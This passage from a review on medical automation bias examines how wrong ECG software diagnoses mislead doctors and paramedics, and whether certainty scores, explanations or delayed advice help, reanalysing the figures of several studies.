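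Assigning the proposals to tracings at random would make a gap of 16 points very unlikely. Even if accuracy varied widely between tracings, with a standard deviation of 30 points, two random halves would be within 6 points of each other about two times in three and 16 points apart less than once in a hundred. Choosing by hand would make such a gap more likely, because a plausible wrong diagnosis is easier to invent for an ambiguous tracing than for a clear one. Splitting the phase 1 answers by the proposal each tracing later carried would show whether the two groups of tracings were equally difficult.

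### Four proposals instead of one

Novotny and colleagues suggest that machines should print several possible diagnoses instead of one. They argue that readers given a single proposal anchor on it and adjust too little, while several proposals make them reason more deliberately. Accuracy was higher with several proposals (phase 3) than with one (phase 2). The odds ratio of 4.43 implies an accuracy of about 70% in phase 3, compared with an average of 60% with one proposal and 42% with none.

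Overall accuracy was higher with four proposals than with one because half of the single proposals in phase 2 were wrong, while every list of four included the correct diagnosis. When the single proposal was correct, the fellows' accuracy was 86%, compared with 70% when they saw a list.

The fellows could have reached 70% accuracy without reasoning any differently. Without help, about 63% of their readings were correct or almost correct. If they recognised the right answer on the list in those cases and picked one of the four answers at random in the rest, accuracy would be 72%. They were also seeing each tracing for the third time. Novotny and colleagues concede that some self-training is possible, though they note that the phases were four weeks apart and the fellows received no feedback.

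Real software cannot guarantee that the right diagnosis is among its suggestions. A rough estimate of how often a list must include it assumes that a list without it does as much harm as a single wrong proposal, leaving accuracy at 34.5%. A single correct proposal raises accuracy by 51 points from that level, and a list containing the right diagnosis raises it by about 35.5. The list therefore does better only if it contains the right diagnosis at least 1.44 times as often as the single proposal is correct. If the software's first choice is right half the time, the list has to include the right diagnosis 72% of the time. If the first choice is right more than about 70% of the time, even a list that always contained the right diagnosis would do worse. The median program in the older European comparison was right on 91% of tracings, so on these numbers most doctors would do better with a single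 proposal.

Some evidence on the assumption about incomplete lists comes from general diagnosis. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, had 90 medical students in Berlin diagnose six simulated patients with shortness of breath. Some students received a list of 17 diagnoses, which included the right one for only three of the six patients, and they knew it might be missing. Accuracy was 75% when the list included the right diagnosis and 43% when it did not, compared with 49% among students who had no list. The 6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

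Another group in Berlin received no list and was told to write down and rank all the diagnoses they considered. If several proposals help by making people weigh alternatives, this instruction should have helped too, but accuracy was 53%, not significantly better than 49%. The students seem to have benefited from seeing the answer and hardly at all from thinking about alternatives.

In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 qualified Japanese physicians 16 written cases and showed half of the physicians ten diagnoses suggested by AI for each case. The list included the right diagnosis in eight cases. Overall accuracy was almost the same with the list (57.4%) as without it (56.3%). With the list, accuracy was 11 percentage points higher in the cases where the list included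 the right diagnosis and 8 points lower in the others. With 88 answers in each group, neither difference was statistically significant. Still, a single wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 8 points in Brno, so these data give no reason to think that ten suggestions without the right answer are safer than one wrong suggestion.

*A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation* (Cairns, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a small ECG trial by a team that overlaps with the Brno one. The team built a program that led readers through a tracing step by step. The readers recorded what they saw, and the program listed every diagnosis for which their notes met at least half of the criteria. Forty-nine people, from students to members of a European cardiology society, took part. They were right in 51.4% of readings with the program and 42.6% without it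 (p = 0.19), and took almost six times as long with it.

This is weak evidence for offering multiple suggestions. Cairns and colleagues break down 139 readings by the number of suggestions, and the program's list contained the right diagnosis in only 53 of them. The readers were right in 58 of the 139, or 42%, which is no better than ordinary reading. This count also cannot be reconciled with the 51.4% accuracy, because even if the other 21 of the 160 readings with the program were all correct, the total would be only 49%. Cairns and colleagues also highlight an accuracy of 70% with seven suggestions, but that was 7 of 10 readings, and with eight suggestions the readers were right in 2 of 8.

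### Whether cardiology training protects

Accuracy fell further between correct and incorrect proposals for fellows outside cardiology than for cardiology fellows (59 points against 43), mostly because correct proposals helped them more. They started with lower accuracy and had more to gain, which accounts for about 14.5 points of the 16-point difference. Greater harm from incorrect proposals accounts for only about 1 point, so the difference gives little support to Bond and colleagues' conclusion that automation bias affects less expert physicians more.

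Their training made the cardiology fellows better readers. Without a proposed diagnosis, they were 13 points more accurate than the other group, and with a wrong one their lead was almost the same, at 14 points. With a correct proposal, the two groups were equally accurate (p = 0.801).

Some evidence still suggests that the other fellows were easier to mislead. They lost 24% of their unaided accuracy, compared with 15% for the cardiology fellows, and agreed with 42.3% of the wrong proposals, compared with 30.7%. With only 15 fellows in each group, the difference in agreement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). It may also reflect differences in knowledge more than in trust of machines, because a doctor who cannot read a tracing has little reason to reject the diagnosis printed on it.

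Less experienced physicians in Japan also followed wrong suggestions more often. In a study by Harada and colleagues, every diagnosis the physician gave was a wrong one from the AI's list in 25.0% of cases for interns, 12.5% for residents and 9.4% for fully trained physicians. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. The least experienced were accurate in 79.7% of readings with a correct suggestion and 19.8% with a wrong one, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. As in Brno, the baseline is reading with a correct suggestion. Without unaided scores, it is unclear how far experience protected the radiologists from wrong suggestions and how far it simply made them better at reading mammograms.

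*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* covers 159,630 routine hospital ECGs. Physicians changed the computer's report on about 30% of them. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%, only slightly more than the least experienced group. These rates alone are weak evidence about automation bias, because accepting a report is a mistake only when the report is wrong.

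### Confidence under wrong proposals

A wrong proposal would do less damage if it left doctors unsure, because an unsure doctor can ask a colleague. Novotny and colleagues report that confidence was lower with wrong proposals than with correct ones, even among fellows who answered correctly. The average confidence ratings for correct answers, on the scale from 1 to 10, were as follows.

| Proposal | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
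|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 6.96 |
| Correct | 8.40 | 7.47 |
| Wrong | 7.76 | 7.05 |

A wrong suggested diagnosis lowered the cardiology fellows' confidence by only 0.2 points compared with no suggestion, and slightly raised the other fellows' confidence. A correct suggestion raised confidence by about half a point in both groups.

These averages are not directly comparable, because different readings were correct in each condition. The fellows who were right despite a wrong proposal were probably the ones who knew the answer best, so one would expect them to be more confident than the average fellow who was right without help. They were not, which suggests that the disagreement unsettled them a little. With correct proposals, confidence rose even though many of the right answers came from fellows who would not have found them alone. According to the conference abstract, confidence across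 all answers, right or wrong, was about one point lower with wrong proposals than with correct ones.

In Berlin, Kämmer and colleagues found that seeing a list of diagnoses raised the students' confidence whether or not the right one was on it. On a scale from 10 to 100, confidence averaged 59 without a list, 73 with a complete list and 68 with a list that lacked the right diagnosis. Students who saw the incomplete list were no more accurate than those without a list.

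In Brno, doctors' confidence was only weakly linked to how good their answers were, and wrong proposals weakened the link further. Without a proposal, the correlation between confidence and the grade of the answer was 0.21 in both groups, on a scale where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they always rise together. With wrong proposals, it fell to 0.12 for cardiology fellows and 0.15 for the others.

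Bond and colleagues infer that a wrong proposed diagnosis makes confidence a less reliable guide to accuracy. But for the fellows outside cardiology, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was just as low when the proposed diagnosis was correct, at 0.12. This may be partly an artefact, because accuracy varies little when nearly every answer is right, but it still leaves some doubt about whether only wrong proposals weaken the link.

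Doctors' confidence would be useful to a hospital if it helped find the readings that need a second look. Bond and colleagues trained a decision tree, a program that learns a series of simple rules from examples, to predict whether an answer was right from the fellow's confidence, age, experience and specialty. Its predictions were correct 64.67% of the time, compared with 58.11% for predicting "right" for every reading. Cardiology fellows, the better-trained group, were more confident than the other fellows when their answers were dangerously incorrect, so a colleague who judged by confidence alone would have had less warning of their errors.

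## How wrong heart attack messages change diagnosis and treatment

The Brno fellows only had to name a diagnosis. When a patient may be having a heart attack, the reading also determines, often within minutes, where an ambulance goes and whether doctors operate.

In a STEMI, a complete blockage of an artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle. The preferred treatment is angioplasty, in which a doctor passes a thin tube through an artery in the groin or arm, inflates a balloon at the blockage and inserts a wire mesh tube, called a stent, to keep the artery open. Procedures that restore blood flow in this way are called revascularization. HSSIB's *12-lead electrocardiograms (ECGs) in ambulance services* (2025), a report from the body that investigates patient safety in England, gives the national time limits. Angioplasty is preferred to a clot-dissolving drug, which is less effective,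 if staff see the patient within 12 hours of the first symptoms and can operate within two hours of when they could have given the drug.

A raised ST segment can have causes other than a heart attack. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026) lists several, including early repolarization (a normal variant), thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, left bundle branch block (a delay in the electrical signal to the heart's left side) and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart).

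Software can therefore raise a false alarm, printing "STEMI" for a patient who has one of these other conditions, or miss a real infarction. A false alarm may lead to a longer journey to a specialist centre, require staff to come in from home at night and result in an unnecessary invasive procedure. A miss delays treatment. In a trial at 29 rural Australian hospitals, *Management of Acute Coronary Syndromes in Patients in Rural Australia*, patients whose STEMI the hospital missed were more likely to die. The delay may not explain all of this, since patients with unusual symptoms or several illnesses may be both harder to diagnose and sicker.

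*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025) cites rates across algorithms of 0% to 42% for false STEMI diagnoses and 22% to 42% for missed ones. Manufacturers' figures look better. HSSIB found that most algorithms correctly ruled out STEMI in 94% to 100% of patients without one and detected it in 77% to 92.8% of patients with one. One algorithm detected only 37% to 47% of borderline cases, where crews most need help.

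Even at these rates, false alarms can outnumber misses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a STEMI, and the software detects 77% of them and correctly rules out STEMI in 94% of the others. It will miss 11 or 12 STEMIs and raise 57 false alarms.

### What the messages did to paramedics' answers

RESPECT, the main experiment on wrong heart attack messages, tested paramedics, so it is only indirect evidence about physicians. The results below come from the 150 paramedics who read their tracings both with and without the messages.

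| Computer message | Accuracy, message hidden | Accuracy, message shown | Change | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84% | 87% | +3.0 points | 1.80 (0.84 to 4.91) |
| Wrong | 77% | 71% | −5.7 points | 0.58 (0.41 to 0.81) |

A 2015 conference abstract by Pilbery and colleagues gives unadjusted odds ratios of 1.31 and 0.76 for the same trial. These are close to the ratios calculated without accounting for the pairing of answers, so they are not evidence of a smaller effect.

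The gain of 3 points is much smaller than the 36 to 50 points in Brno. The paramedics had less room to improve, because they were right in 84% of readings without help and only had to answer yes or no. They also seem to have followed the computer less than the Pittsburgh residents did, and to have been better at ignoring it when it was wrong. Among the paramedics' unaided answers that differed from the message, a net 19% changed to match it when it was correct and a net 7% when it was wrong, compared with 32% and 24% for the residents. The 19% is imprecise (roughly 3% to 35%, before any allowance for clustering).

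Distrust may be part of the reason. HSSIB found that most English ambulance crews did not trust the software's STEMI diagnoses. Many used them only to check their own reading, and some had learned in training not to read them at all. HSSIB's interviews took place about a decade after RESPECT, which ran in March and April 2013, so RESPECT's volunteers may have had different attitudes.

Distrust of the software protects crews from false alarms, but it also leads them to dismiss correct warnings. HSSIB describes a 29-year-old woman with chest pain whose printout indicated a probable heart attack. A paramedic and a technician, each with more than eight years' experience, read the tracing as normal. She stayed at home and died after a cardiac arrest later that day. In another case, the software flagged an abnormality in an 85-year-old woman, but the crew discounted it because they had seen movement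 and interference produce inaccurate readings before. She died of a heart attack the same day. HSSIB chose these cases because something went wrong, so they can't show how often crews reject correct warnings. They suggest, however, that false alarms can harm later patients by making crews more likely to ignore the software's messages.

In RESPECT, 41% of the 254 paramedics who consented dropped out. This should not have created a false difference between shown and hidden messages, because every remaining paramedic read the same tracings both ways, but it does make the result harder to apply to paramedics in general. Pilbery and colleagues found that those who finished and those who left were similar except in the hours they had spent studying ECGs, and they suggest that people who thought they had done badly may not have come back. If weaker readers were more likely to leave and also rely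 more on the computer, the trial underestimated the computer's influence. Pilbery and colleagues also discarded 605 readings that had no matching reading from the other session. Using these to compare paramedics who saw a message with others who read the same tracing without it would have been a useful check on the effect of the dropout.

RESPECT was a feasibility study, meant to show whether a larger, definitive trial was possible and how large it would have to be. When the computer message was correct, readings of the same tracing had an intraclass correlation of 0.17, so 38 readings of one tracing provided about as much information as five independent readings. Doubling the number of paramedics would raise that only to five and a half. A larger trial would need many more tracings, each with a reliable reference reading, as well as more paramedics. Pilbery and colleagues warned that the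 necessary size might be prohibitive, and no definitive trial appears to have followed.

For wrong messages, the correlations were only 0.06 for paramedics and 0.01 for tracings, so the harm was apparently spread fairly evenly across both.

### False alarms and missed infarctions

Half of the wrong messages in RESPECT were false alarms and half were missed infarctions, but Pilbery and colleagues report only the combined results. The wrong messages turned a net 51 of 900 readings from right to wrong. If all 51 came from the missed infarctions, those messages lowered accuracy by 11 points and the false alarms had no net effect. The totals are equally consistent with the reverse or with an even split.

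The low correlation between readings of the same tracing weakly suggests that both kinds of wrong message did harm. If only one kind had, the effect should have varied more from tracing to tracing. But correlations this small are hard to estimate, and a moderate difference between the two kinds could easily have gone undetected. Separate results for each kind would not have settled the question either, because with 450 pairs of readings per kind, the two losses would have had to differ by about 6 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

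There are reasons to expect either error to mislead people more. A reader can check the tracing for an infarction that the computer wrongly reports, but has no reason to look again when the printout omits one. But a paramedic who is afraid of leaving a heart attack patient at home has more reason to accept a warning than reassurance. Pilbery and colleagues mention that consequences may influence referrals in a similar way. Earlier studies found that 20% to 31% of paramedics' referrals for angioplasty were false positives, possibly because an unnecessary trip to the specialist centre seems less serious than an unnecessary dose of a clot-dissolving drug. Neither mistake has consequences in an online test, so even separate RESPECT results for each error might not have shown which one misleads crews more at work.

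The software's messages also vary when it misses an infarction. HSSIB reviewed nine ambulance service investigations into missed STEMIs. The software printed "STEMI" in only one case but reported some kind of abnormality in the other eight. One manufacturer's guide lists 12 pages of possible statements. A vague warning may make a crew look harder and "normal ECG" may stop them looking, but an experiment that classifies messages only as right or wrong puts both in the same category.

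A message can describe the tracing correctly and still miss a blocked artery. RESPECT judged messages against two doctors' readings of the tracing, so a message that reported no STEMI on a tracing without a STEMI pattern counted as correct even if the patient had a blocked artery. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* (2026) describes an international evaluation in which the standard STEMI criteria detected about 33% of the blocked arteries found by angiography. A newer AI program detected about 81% and correctly cleared more than 90% of patients without a blockage. Newer programs may therefore reduce such misses, but the evaluation did not test whether they get patients treated sooner.

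In a trial in Madrid, Martínez Losas, Higueras Nafría and colleagues (*Influencia de la interpretación computarizada en la lectura del electrocardiograma*, 2016) randomly divided 123 doctors at an ECG course into two groups. Both groups read the same 12 tracings, but 56 doctors saw the original computer statements and 67 did not. Six of the statements were correct and six were wrong. On the tracings with correct statements, accuracy was 54.7% without the statements and 62.8% with them. On those with wrong statements, it was 35.8% without them and 21.1% with them.

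One of the tracings that the software misread showed pericarditis. Of the doctors who saw no computer statement, 32.8% diagnosed it correctly, compared with 16.1% of those who saw the wrong statement. Martínez Losas and colleagues do not give the software's wording, so it is unclear whether the statement falsely reported a heart attack. They report a p-value of 0.096, but comparing the two percentages directly gives about 0.03. Their value probably compares scores on the 0-to-2 scale they used to mark answers. The interval around the 17-point loss is wide, from about 2 to 32 points.

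Two of the correct statements identified real infarctions. Accuracy was 9 points higher with the statement on one tracing (83.9% vs 74.6%) and 4 points higher on the other (76.8% vs 73.1%). As in RESPECT, most readers recognised the infarctions without help, so the software could add little.

Nurses had more to gain from correct statements than doctors did. In *La interpretación computarizada del electrocardiograma*, the same team repeated the experiment with 125 nurses, and correct statements raised their accuracy on the two infarctions from 40.6% to 48.2% and from 27.5% to 50.0%. The nurses' pericarditis result is unreliable because it is identical to the doctors' result, down to the p-value, and 32.8% does not correspond to a whole number of the 69 nurses in the group without statements. Someone probably copied the row from the doctors' table.

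### When the treatment changes and the reading does not

In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten asked 105 internal and emergency medicine residents at teaching conferences what they saw on an ECG and what they would do. Each resident heard a short case history of a patient with chest pain and took a handout from a concealed stack. The handout showed the ECG with or without a false computer statement of an acute heart attack beside it. The patient actually had pericarditis.

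Residents classified the tracing as diagnostic of ischemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle) or infarction, as nondiagnostic, or as normal. They then chose between urgent revascularization, maximal drug treatment for ischemia, and minimal drug treatment. The correct answers were "nondiagnostic" and minimal drug treatment.

The two groups' readings did not differ significantly (P = 0.62), but their treatment choices did. Of the residents who saw the false statement, 30% recommended revascularization, compared with 10% of the others (P = 0.01). Among the 48 residents who called the tracing diagnostic, 54% of those who saw the false statement recommended revascularization, compared with 25% of those who did not (P = 0.048).

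With groups of 56 and 49 residents, only one set of whole numbers fits all these percentages.

| | False statement | No statement |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 56 | 49 |
| Called the tracing diagnostic | 28 (50%) | 20 (41%) |
| Of these, recommended revascularization | 15 (54%) | 5 (25%) |
| Called it nondiagnostic or normal | 28 (50%) | 29 (59%) |
| Of these, recommended revascularization | 2 (7%) | 0 (0%) |
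| Recommended revascularization overall | 17 (30%) | 5 (10%) |

In the counts behind the first result, residents who saw the false statement were 9 percentage points more likely to misread the tracing as diagnostic, about the same as the losses of accuracy in Pittsburgh and Brno. The trial had so few residents that the 95% confidence interval runs from 10 points less likely to 28 points more likely. It was too small to detect an effect of the usual size, so it gives no good evidence that the statement had no effect on readings.

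Low statistical power does not fully explain these results. Even if the statement did raise the share of "diagnostic" readings from 41% to 50%, recommendations for revascularization would have risen only from 10% to between 12% and 13%, not to the observed 30%, had residents chosen treatment at the same rates as those who saw no statement. Most of the 20-point difference is between residents who put the tracing in the same category but recommended different treatment.

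The categories may explain much of this. "Diagnostic of ischemia or infarct" covers both a resident who suspects mild ischemia and one who is sure that an artery is blocked, and only the second has a strong reason to recommend an urgent procedure. A false "acute MI" (myocardial infarction) statement could make the first resident as sure as the second without changing the category they choose. If so, the statement did change how residents read the ECG, but the question was too coarse to detect it. A rating of how likely an infarction was, say from 0 to 100, would have shown whether this happened.

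Residents may instead have kept their own reading but treated the computer's as a second opinion. A doctor who is unsure about a tracing has some reason to act more urgently if a colleague sees an infarction. But the resident's and the software's readings were not independent, because both were based on the same raised ST segments, and Pilbery and colleagues found that people and computers tend to misread similar tracings. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between, for example, an ECG and a blood test.

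Residents may also have thought about blame, since a doctor who wrongly ignores a printed heart attack warning leaves a record of having ignored it. Southern and Arnsten's results cannot separate this motive from the others. Asking residents why they made their choices would have helped a little, although people don't always know or admit their reasons.

Chance could also explain the 20-point difference. The interval runs from about 5 to 35 points, so some effect is likely, but its size is very uncertain. The trial was only quasi-randomized because residents picked their own handouts. They picked from a concealed stack, so deliberate choice is unlikely, but with only 105 people, one group could by chance have included more residents who favour aggressive treatment.

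The comparison of 54% with 25% is weaker evidence than that of 30% with 10%, although it looks more striking and seems to isolate the effect on treatment by holding the reading constant. Whether residents saw the false statement depended on which handout they picked, but whether they counted as calling the tracing diagnostic depended on their own answers, which the statement may have influenced. The 28 and the 20 residents who called it diagnostic may therefore differ in more than whether they saw the statement.

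If the residents with the false statement had called the tracing diagnostic at the same rate as the others, about 23 would have done so instead of 28. The extra five may have been the most inclined to believe the computer, and all five may have recommended revascularization. Without them, the figure would be 10 of 23, or 43%, and the difference from the other group's 25% could easily be due to chance. The bias could also run the other way, if the statement led hesitant residents to call the tracing diagnostic but they then held back from recommending a procedure. The comparison is fragile in any case, because if just one of the 15 residents with the false statement who recommended revascularization had chosen drugs instead, the p-value would have risen from 0.048 to about 0.08.

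The comparison of 30% with 10% avoids this problem because it includes everyone who took a handout. It supports a modest version of Southern and Arnsten's conclusion: for this one tracing, an experiment that recorded only the reading would probably underestimate the effect of wrong statements on decisions. Whether the same holds for other errors is unknown, and neither this trial nor RESPECT tested whether software that misses an infarction makes doctors withhold treatment. Massel, Dawdy and Melendez (2000), in *Strict reliance on a computer algorithm or measurable ST segment criteria*, warned that relying strictly on a program could lead to errors in deciding who should receive clot-dissolving drugs. They had three cardiologists read 75 tracings twice, which can show how much a program and experts disagree, but not how doctors respond to the program.

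Hospital records offer indirect evidence about misses. Mawri, Michaels and colleagues (2016), in *The Comparison of Physician to Computer Interpreted Electrocardiograms on ST-elevation Myocardial Infarction*, studied 340 patients with a confirmed STEMI, of whom the software had missed 102 (30%). Until mid-2006, a triage nurse reviewed the first ECG. After that, an emergency physician read it within 10 minutes, and the median time from arrival to reopening the artery fell from 113 minutes to 85. This is consistent with missed infarctions delaying treatment when nobody with enough training checks the printout promptly. However, the two periods span more than six years, and the hospital may have become faster for other reasons. The median time to call in the angioplasty team fell by only 3 minutes, from 19 to 16, so most of the 28-minute drop probably had other causes.

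A second reader can also stop a false alarm before it leads to a procedure. HSSIB found that specialist centres that let ambulance crews discuss a suspected STEMI with cardiology staff had reduced how often their teams assembled unnecessarily. The residents in Southern and Arnsten's trial had no one to consult, so the 20-point difference in their recommendations is probably larger than the difference in procedures would be in a hospital where a cardiologist must agree first.

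## Whether certainty scores, explanations or delayed advice protect readers

Hospitals cannot always provide a second reader, so researchers have also tried changing what the first reader sees. They have added a score for the software's certainty, a written explanation or marks on the tracing. They have also withheld the computer's diagnosis until the reader has answered.

A fair test of certainty scores, explanations or delayed advice must include wrong computer statements, shown both with and without the feature being tested. It must also include correct statements, because a display that made doctors distrust everything the software printed would protect them from its errors but keep them from benefiting when it was right. Most of the experiments so far lack at least one of these comparisons, and in two of them the advice was never wrong.

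### Certainty scores

ECG machines already print words such as "possible" and "probable", but Knoery, Bond and colleagues (2019) point out in *SPICED-ACS* that nobody knows how these words affect readers. A percentage might help readers decide which statements to doubt if it tends to be low when the statement is wrong.

In an online survey, Knoery and colleagues asked 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff whether each of 36 tracings showed a STEMI. Twelve did, 12 were normal, and 12 had borderline changes that did not meet the criteria. Every tracing came with the same story of a sweating 45-year-old man with sudden chest pain. Most carried an invented "computer certainty index for a STEMI", which was low (0 to 20%), medium (30 to 60%) or high (80 to 100%). A score counted as correct if it was high on a STEMI or low on a tracing without one. The team classed the score as correct or incorrect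 for 1,992 readings, and it was incorrect for 1,086 of them (55%).

The paper's main conclusion is that a certainty score improves accuracy (odds ratio 1.063, 95% confidence interval 1.022 to 1.106), but its own counts show lower accuracy with a score. Participants were right in 1,868 of 2,535 readings with a score (73.7%). Subtracting these from the totals leaves 574 right out of 727 readings without a score (79.0%), which gives an odds ratio of 0.75 for readings with a score compared with those without.

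The published 1.063 seems to be a different ratio, read in the wrong direction. Dividing the percentage of wrong answers that came from readings with a score (81.3%) by the same percentage for right answers (76.5%) gives 1.063, so a value above 1 means that readings with a score were wrong more often. A confidence interval calculated the same way matches the published one to three decimal places. The same mistake probably affects the finding that cardiology doctors were the only group to improve significantly, and they were more likely the only group to do significantly worse.

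The odds ratios for the separate score levels do fit the counts, and they imply the following accuracies.

| Certainty score for a STEMI | Readings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 727 | 79.0% |
| Low | 815 | 81.2% |
| Medium | 906 | 74.8% |
| High | 814 | 64.9% |

Knoery and colleagues suggest that a low score creates doubt and makes readers study the tracing more closely. But the score gave the certainty "for a STEMI", so a reader could easily take 10% to mean "probably not a STEMI", which was correct for 24 of the 36 tracings. A high score may have led some readers to see a STEMI that was not there.

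Differences between the tracings may also explain the pattern. The four counts of readings are just short of 8, 9, 10 and 9 times 91, and the shortfalls add up to the 14 answers that participants left blank. Everyone therefore seems to have seen the same number of tracings at each level, and probably the same tracings. If so, the nine with high scores may have been harder than the eight without scores. If accuracy varied between tracings with a standard deviation of 20 points, two groups this small would differ by 14 points or more about one time in seven, even if the scores had no effect.

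Readers' accuracy did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect certainty scores. Readers may have largely ignored the scores, or differences between the tracings may have hidden an effect. The scores were wrong more often than right, so the survey could not show whether scores that tracked the software's errors would protect readers.

Two trials of advice from language models, which are programs that generate text, offer only indirect evidence because neither tested ECG reading. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for those with error-free advice. As with the published drops in Brno, this difference includes any benefit of correct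 advice, so it does not show how much worse doctors did than they would have without advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) gave 72 doctors advice that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light derived from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is more encouraging than the ECG survey, perhaps because the ratings were informative. However, the score combines cases with correct and wrong advice, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from rejecting errors.

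### Written explanations

An explanation gives the reader something to check. If the software's explanation for diagnosing atrial fibrillation is that P waves are absent, a doctor who can see P waves has a good reason to reject the diagnosis. But a plausible explanation can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, tested this with 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena, Italy. The doctors read 20 tracings, each with a short case description, and received diagnoses and explanations from a simulated AI. Six of the diagnoses (30%) were wrong. A cardiologist wrote the explanations, eight of which were wrong or not fully relevant, so at least two correct diagnoses had a faulty explanation. The experimenters made the first five diagnoses and explanations correct to avoid putting readers off early, so six of the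 remaining 15 diagnoses (40%) were wrong.

One group of 21 doctors gave their own diagnosis, then could revise it after seeing the AI's diagnosis and again after seeing the explanation. The other 23 saw the AI's diagnosis with the tracing from the start, gave an answer, and then saw the explanation. Accuracy over all 20 tracings was as follows.

| Group and stage | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
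| Own diagnosis first: unaided | 45% | 66% |
| Own diagnosis first: after the AI's diagnosis | 63% | 68% |
| Own diagnosis first: after the explanation | 67% | 69% |
| AI's diagnosis at once: before the explanation | 83% | 82% |
| AI's diagnosis at once: after the explanation | 82% | 82% |

The explanations changed accuracy by between −1 and +4 points, and their overall effect was not statistically significant. All participants saw the explanations only after they had answered with the AI's diagnosis in view, so the experiment did not test explanations shown alongside the diagnosis.

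This flat average could hide an effect of explanations on how doctors respond to wrong advice. Cabitza and colleagues looked for one in the group that gave its own diagnosis first. Doctors who started with the right answer and received wrong advice from the AI were less likely to keep their answer after reading the explanation. Those who started with a wrong answer and received correct advice were more likely to switch to the right one. The explanations seem to have made the advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

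This is the most direct evidence on explanations, but it rests on few readings. The 21 doctors made 126 readings of tracings with wrong advice, and only those that were right before the advice could show this harm. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025), a further analysis of the same data, reports that before doctors saw the advice, their answers matched the AI's in 61% of readings and were right in 54%. When the AI was right, every matching answer was also right, so the 7-point difference must come from the six tracings where it was wrong. Those tracings supplied 30% of all readings. Matching and right answers together can't exceed that 30%, and matching answers must lead by 7 points, so right answers make up at most 11.5 points. Doctors were therefore right before the advice in at most about 48 of the 126 readings, or 38%.

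In *Painting the Black Box White* (2023), the same doctors rated each explanation for how comprehensible, appropriate and useful it was. They rated the wrong explanations about as highly as the correct ones, which is evidence against the idea that readers will catch an error by checking the stated reason. Higher ratings went with more changes of diagnosis after the explanation (correlation 0.57). The correlation was stronger for changes from wrong to right (0.52) than for changes from right to wrong (0.39), and the latter correlation could be due to chance.

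Doctors changed their answers more often after the explanation when the AI's diagnosis was right than when it was wrong. They may have been telling good advice from bad, or there may have been more wrong answers to fix when the AI was right. Novices trusted AI more at the end of the session than at the start, although three in ten of its diagnoses had been wrong. Experts' trust did not rise significantly. In this experiment, doctors' good ratings of an explanation were a poor guide to whether it was correct.

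Outside ECG reading, *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* compared tables, flowcharts, decision trees and highlighted text in an experiment with 22 physicians and a conversational AI. Mental effort and efficiency differed between formats, and trust was higher with highlighted text, but accuracy did not differ significantly. With so few physicians, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

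### Advice after a first reading

Delaying the computer's advice is appealing because readers have to study the tracing before the advice can influence them, and any disagreement with the software is then easy to see.

The Siena results seem to count against delaying the advice. Averaged over novices and experts, accuracy was 54% unaided, 66% with delayed advice and 82% with immediate advice. The AI alone was right on 70% of the tracings, so doctors who received delayed advice would have done better by copying it. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that people stick to a diagnosis once they have committed to it, even when the advice against it is correct. The experts improved by only 2 points after seeing the AI's diagnosis, which fits this explanation well.

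The 16-point gap between delayed and immediate advice is suspiciously large, though. Even if the doctors with immediate advice accepted every correct diagnosis, that would account for only 70 of their 82 points. At least 12 points must therefore come from the tracings with wrong advice, which means these doctors read at least 40% of those tracings correctly. The unaided doctors read at most about 38% of them correctly. Taken at face value, these figures imply that showing a wrong diagnosis immediately did no harm, which would contradict the losses in Pittsburgh, Brno and RESPECT.

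A likelier explanation is that the two groups differed in something besides the timing of the advice. Cabitza and colleagues assigned doctors at random and describe the groups as equal in expertise. But the group with immediate advice never read the tracings unaided, so we can't check whether its doctors were already better readers. The answer format may also have mattered, as in Brno, because only the delayed group had to write a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

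These results don't show whether delay helps doctors reject wrong advice, because the published accuracies combine correct and wrong advice. Cabitza and colleagues report that doctors changed about 3 in 20 diagnoses because of the AI and that just under half of these changes led to mistakes, but these figures are inconsistent with the 12-point rise in accuracy. If only slightly more than half of the changes were corrections, accuracy could have risen by about 8 points at most.

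Despite their results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend asking doctors for a first reading before they see the advice, both when a hospital introduces such software and at regular intervals afterwards. Doing so keeps doctors in practice and records their initial answers. The hospital could then count how often doctors change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, which most of the older ECG experiments could not do.

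A more drastic option is never to show the advice to the reader, so that a wrong computer statement cannot persuade anyone. Cabitza and colleagues simulated a system in which the software compares its diagnosis with the doctor's and, if they differ, sends the tracing to a second doctor, who decides without seeing either opinion. On the Siena tracings, this system would have reached 63% accuracy, compared with 54% for a single unaided doctor and 66% with delayed advice. It would have needed a second doctor for 39% of the tracings. It would miss any error that the first doctor and the software share, because no second doctor would see the tracing. Such errors were common in Siena, where doctors reading alone were wrong on most of the tracings that the AI got wrong.

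### Marks on the tracing

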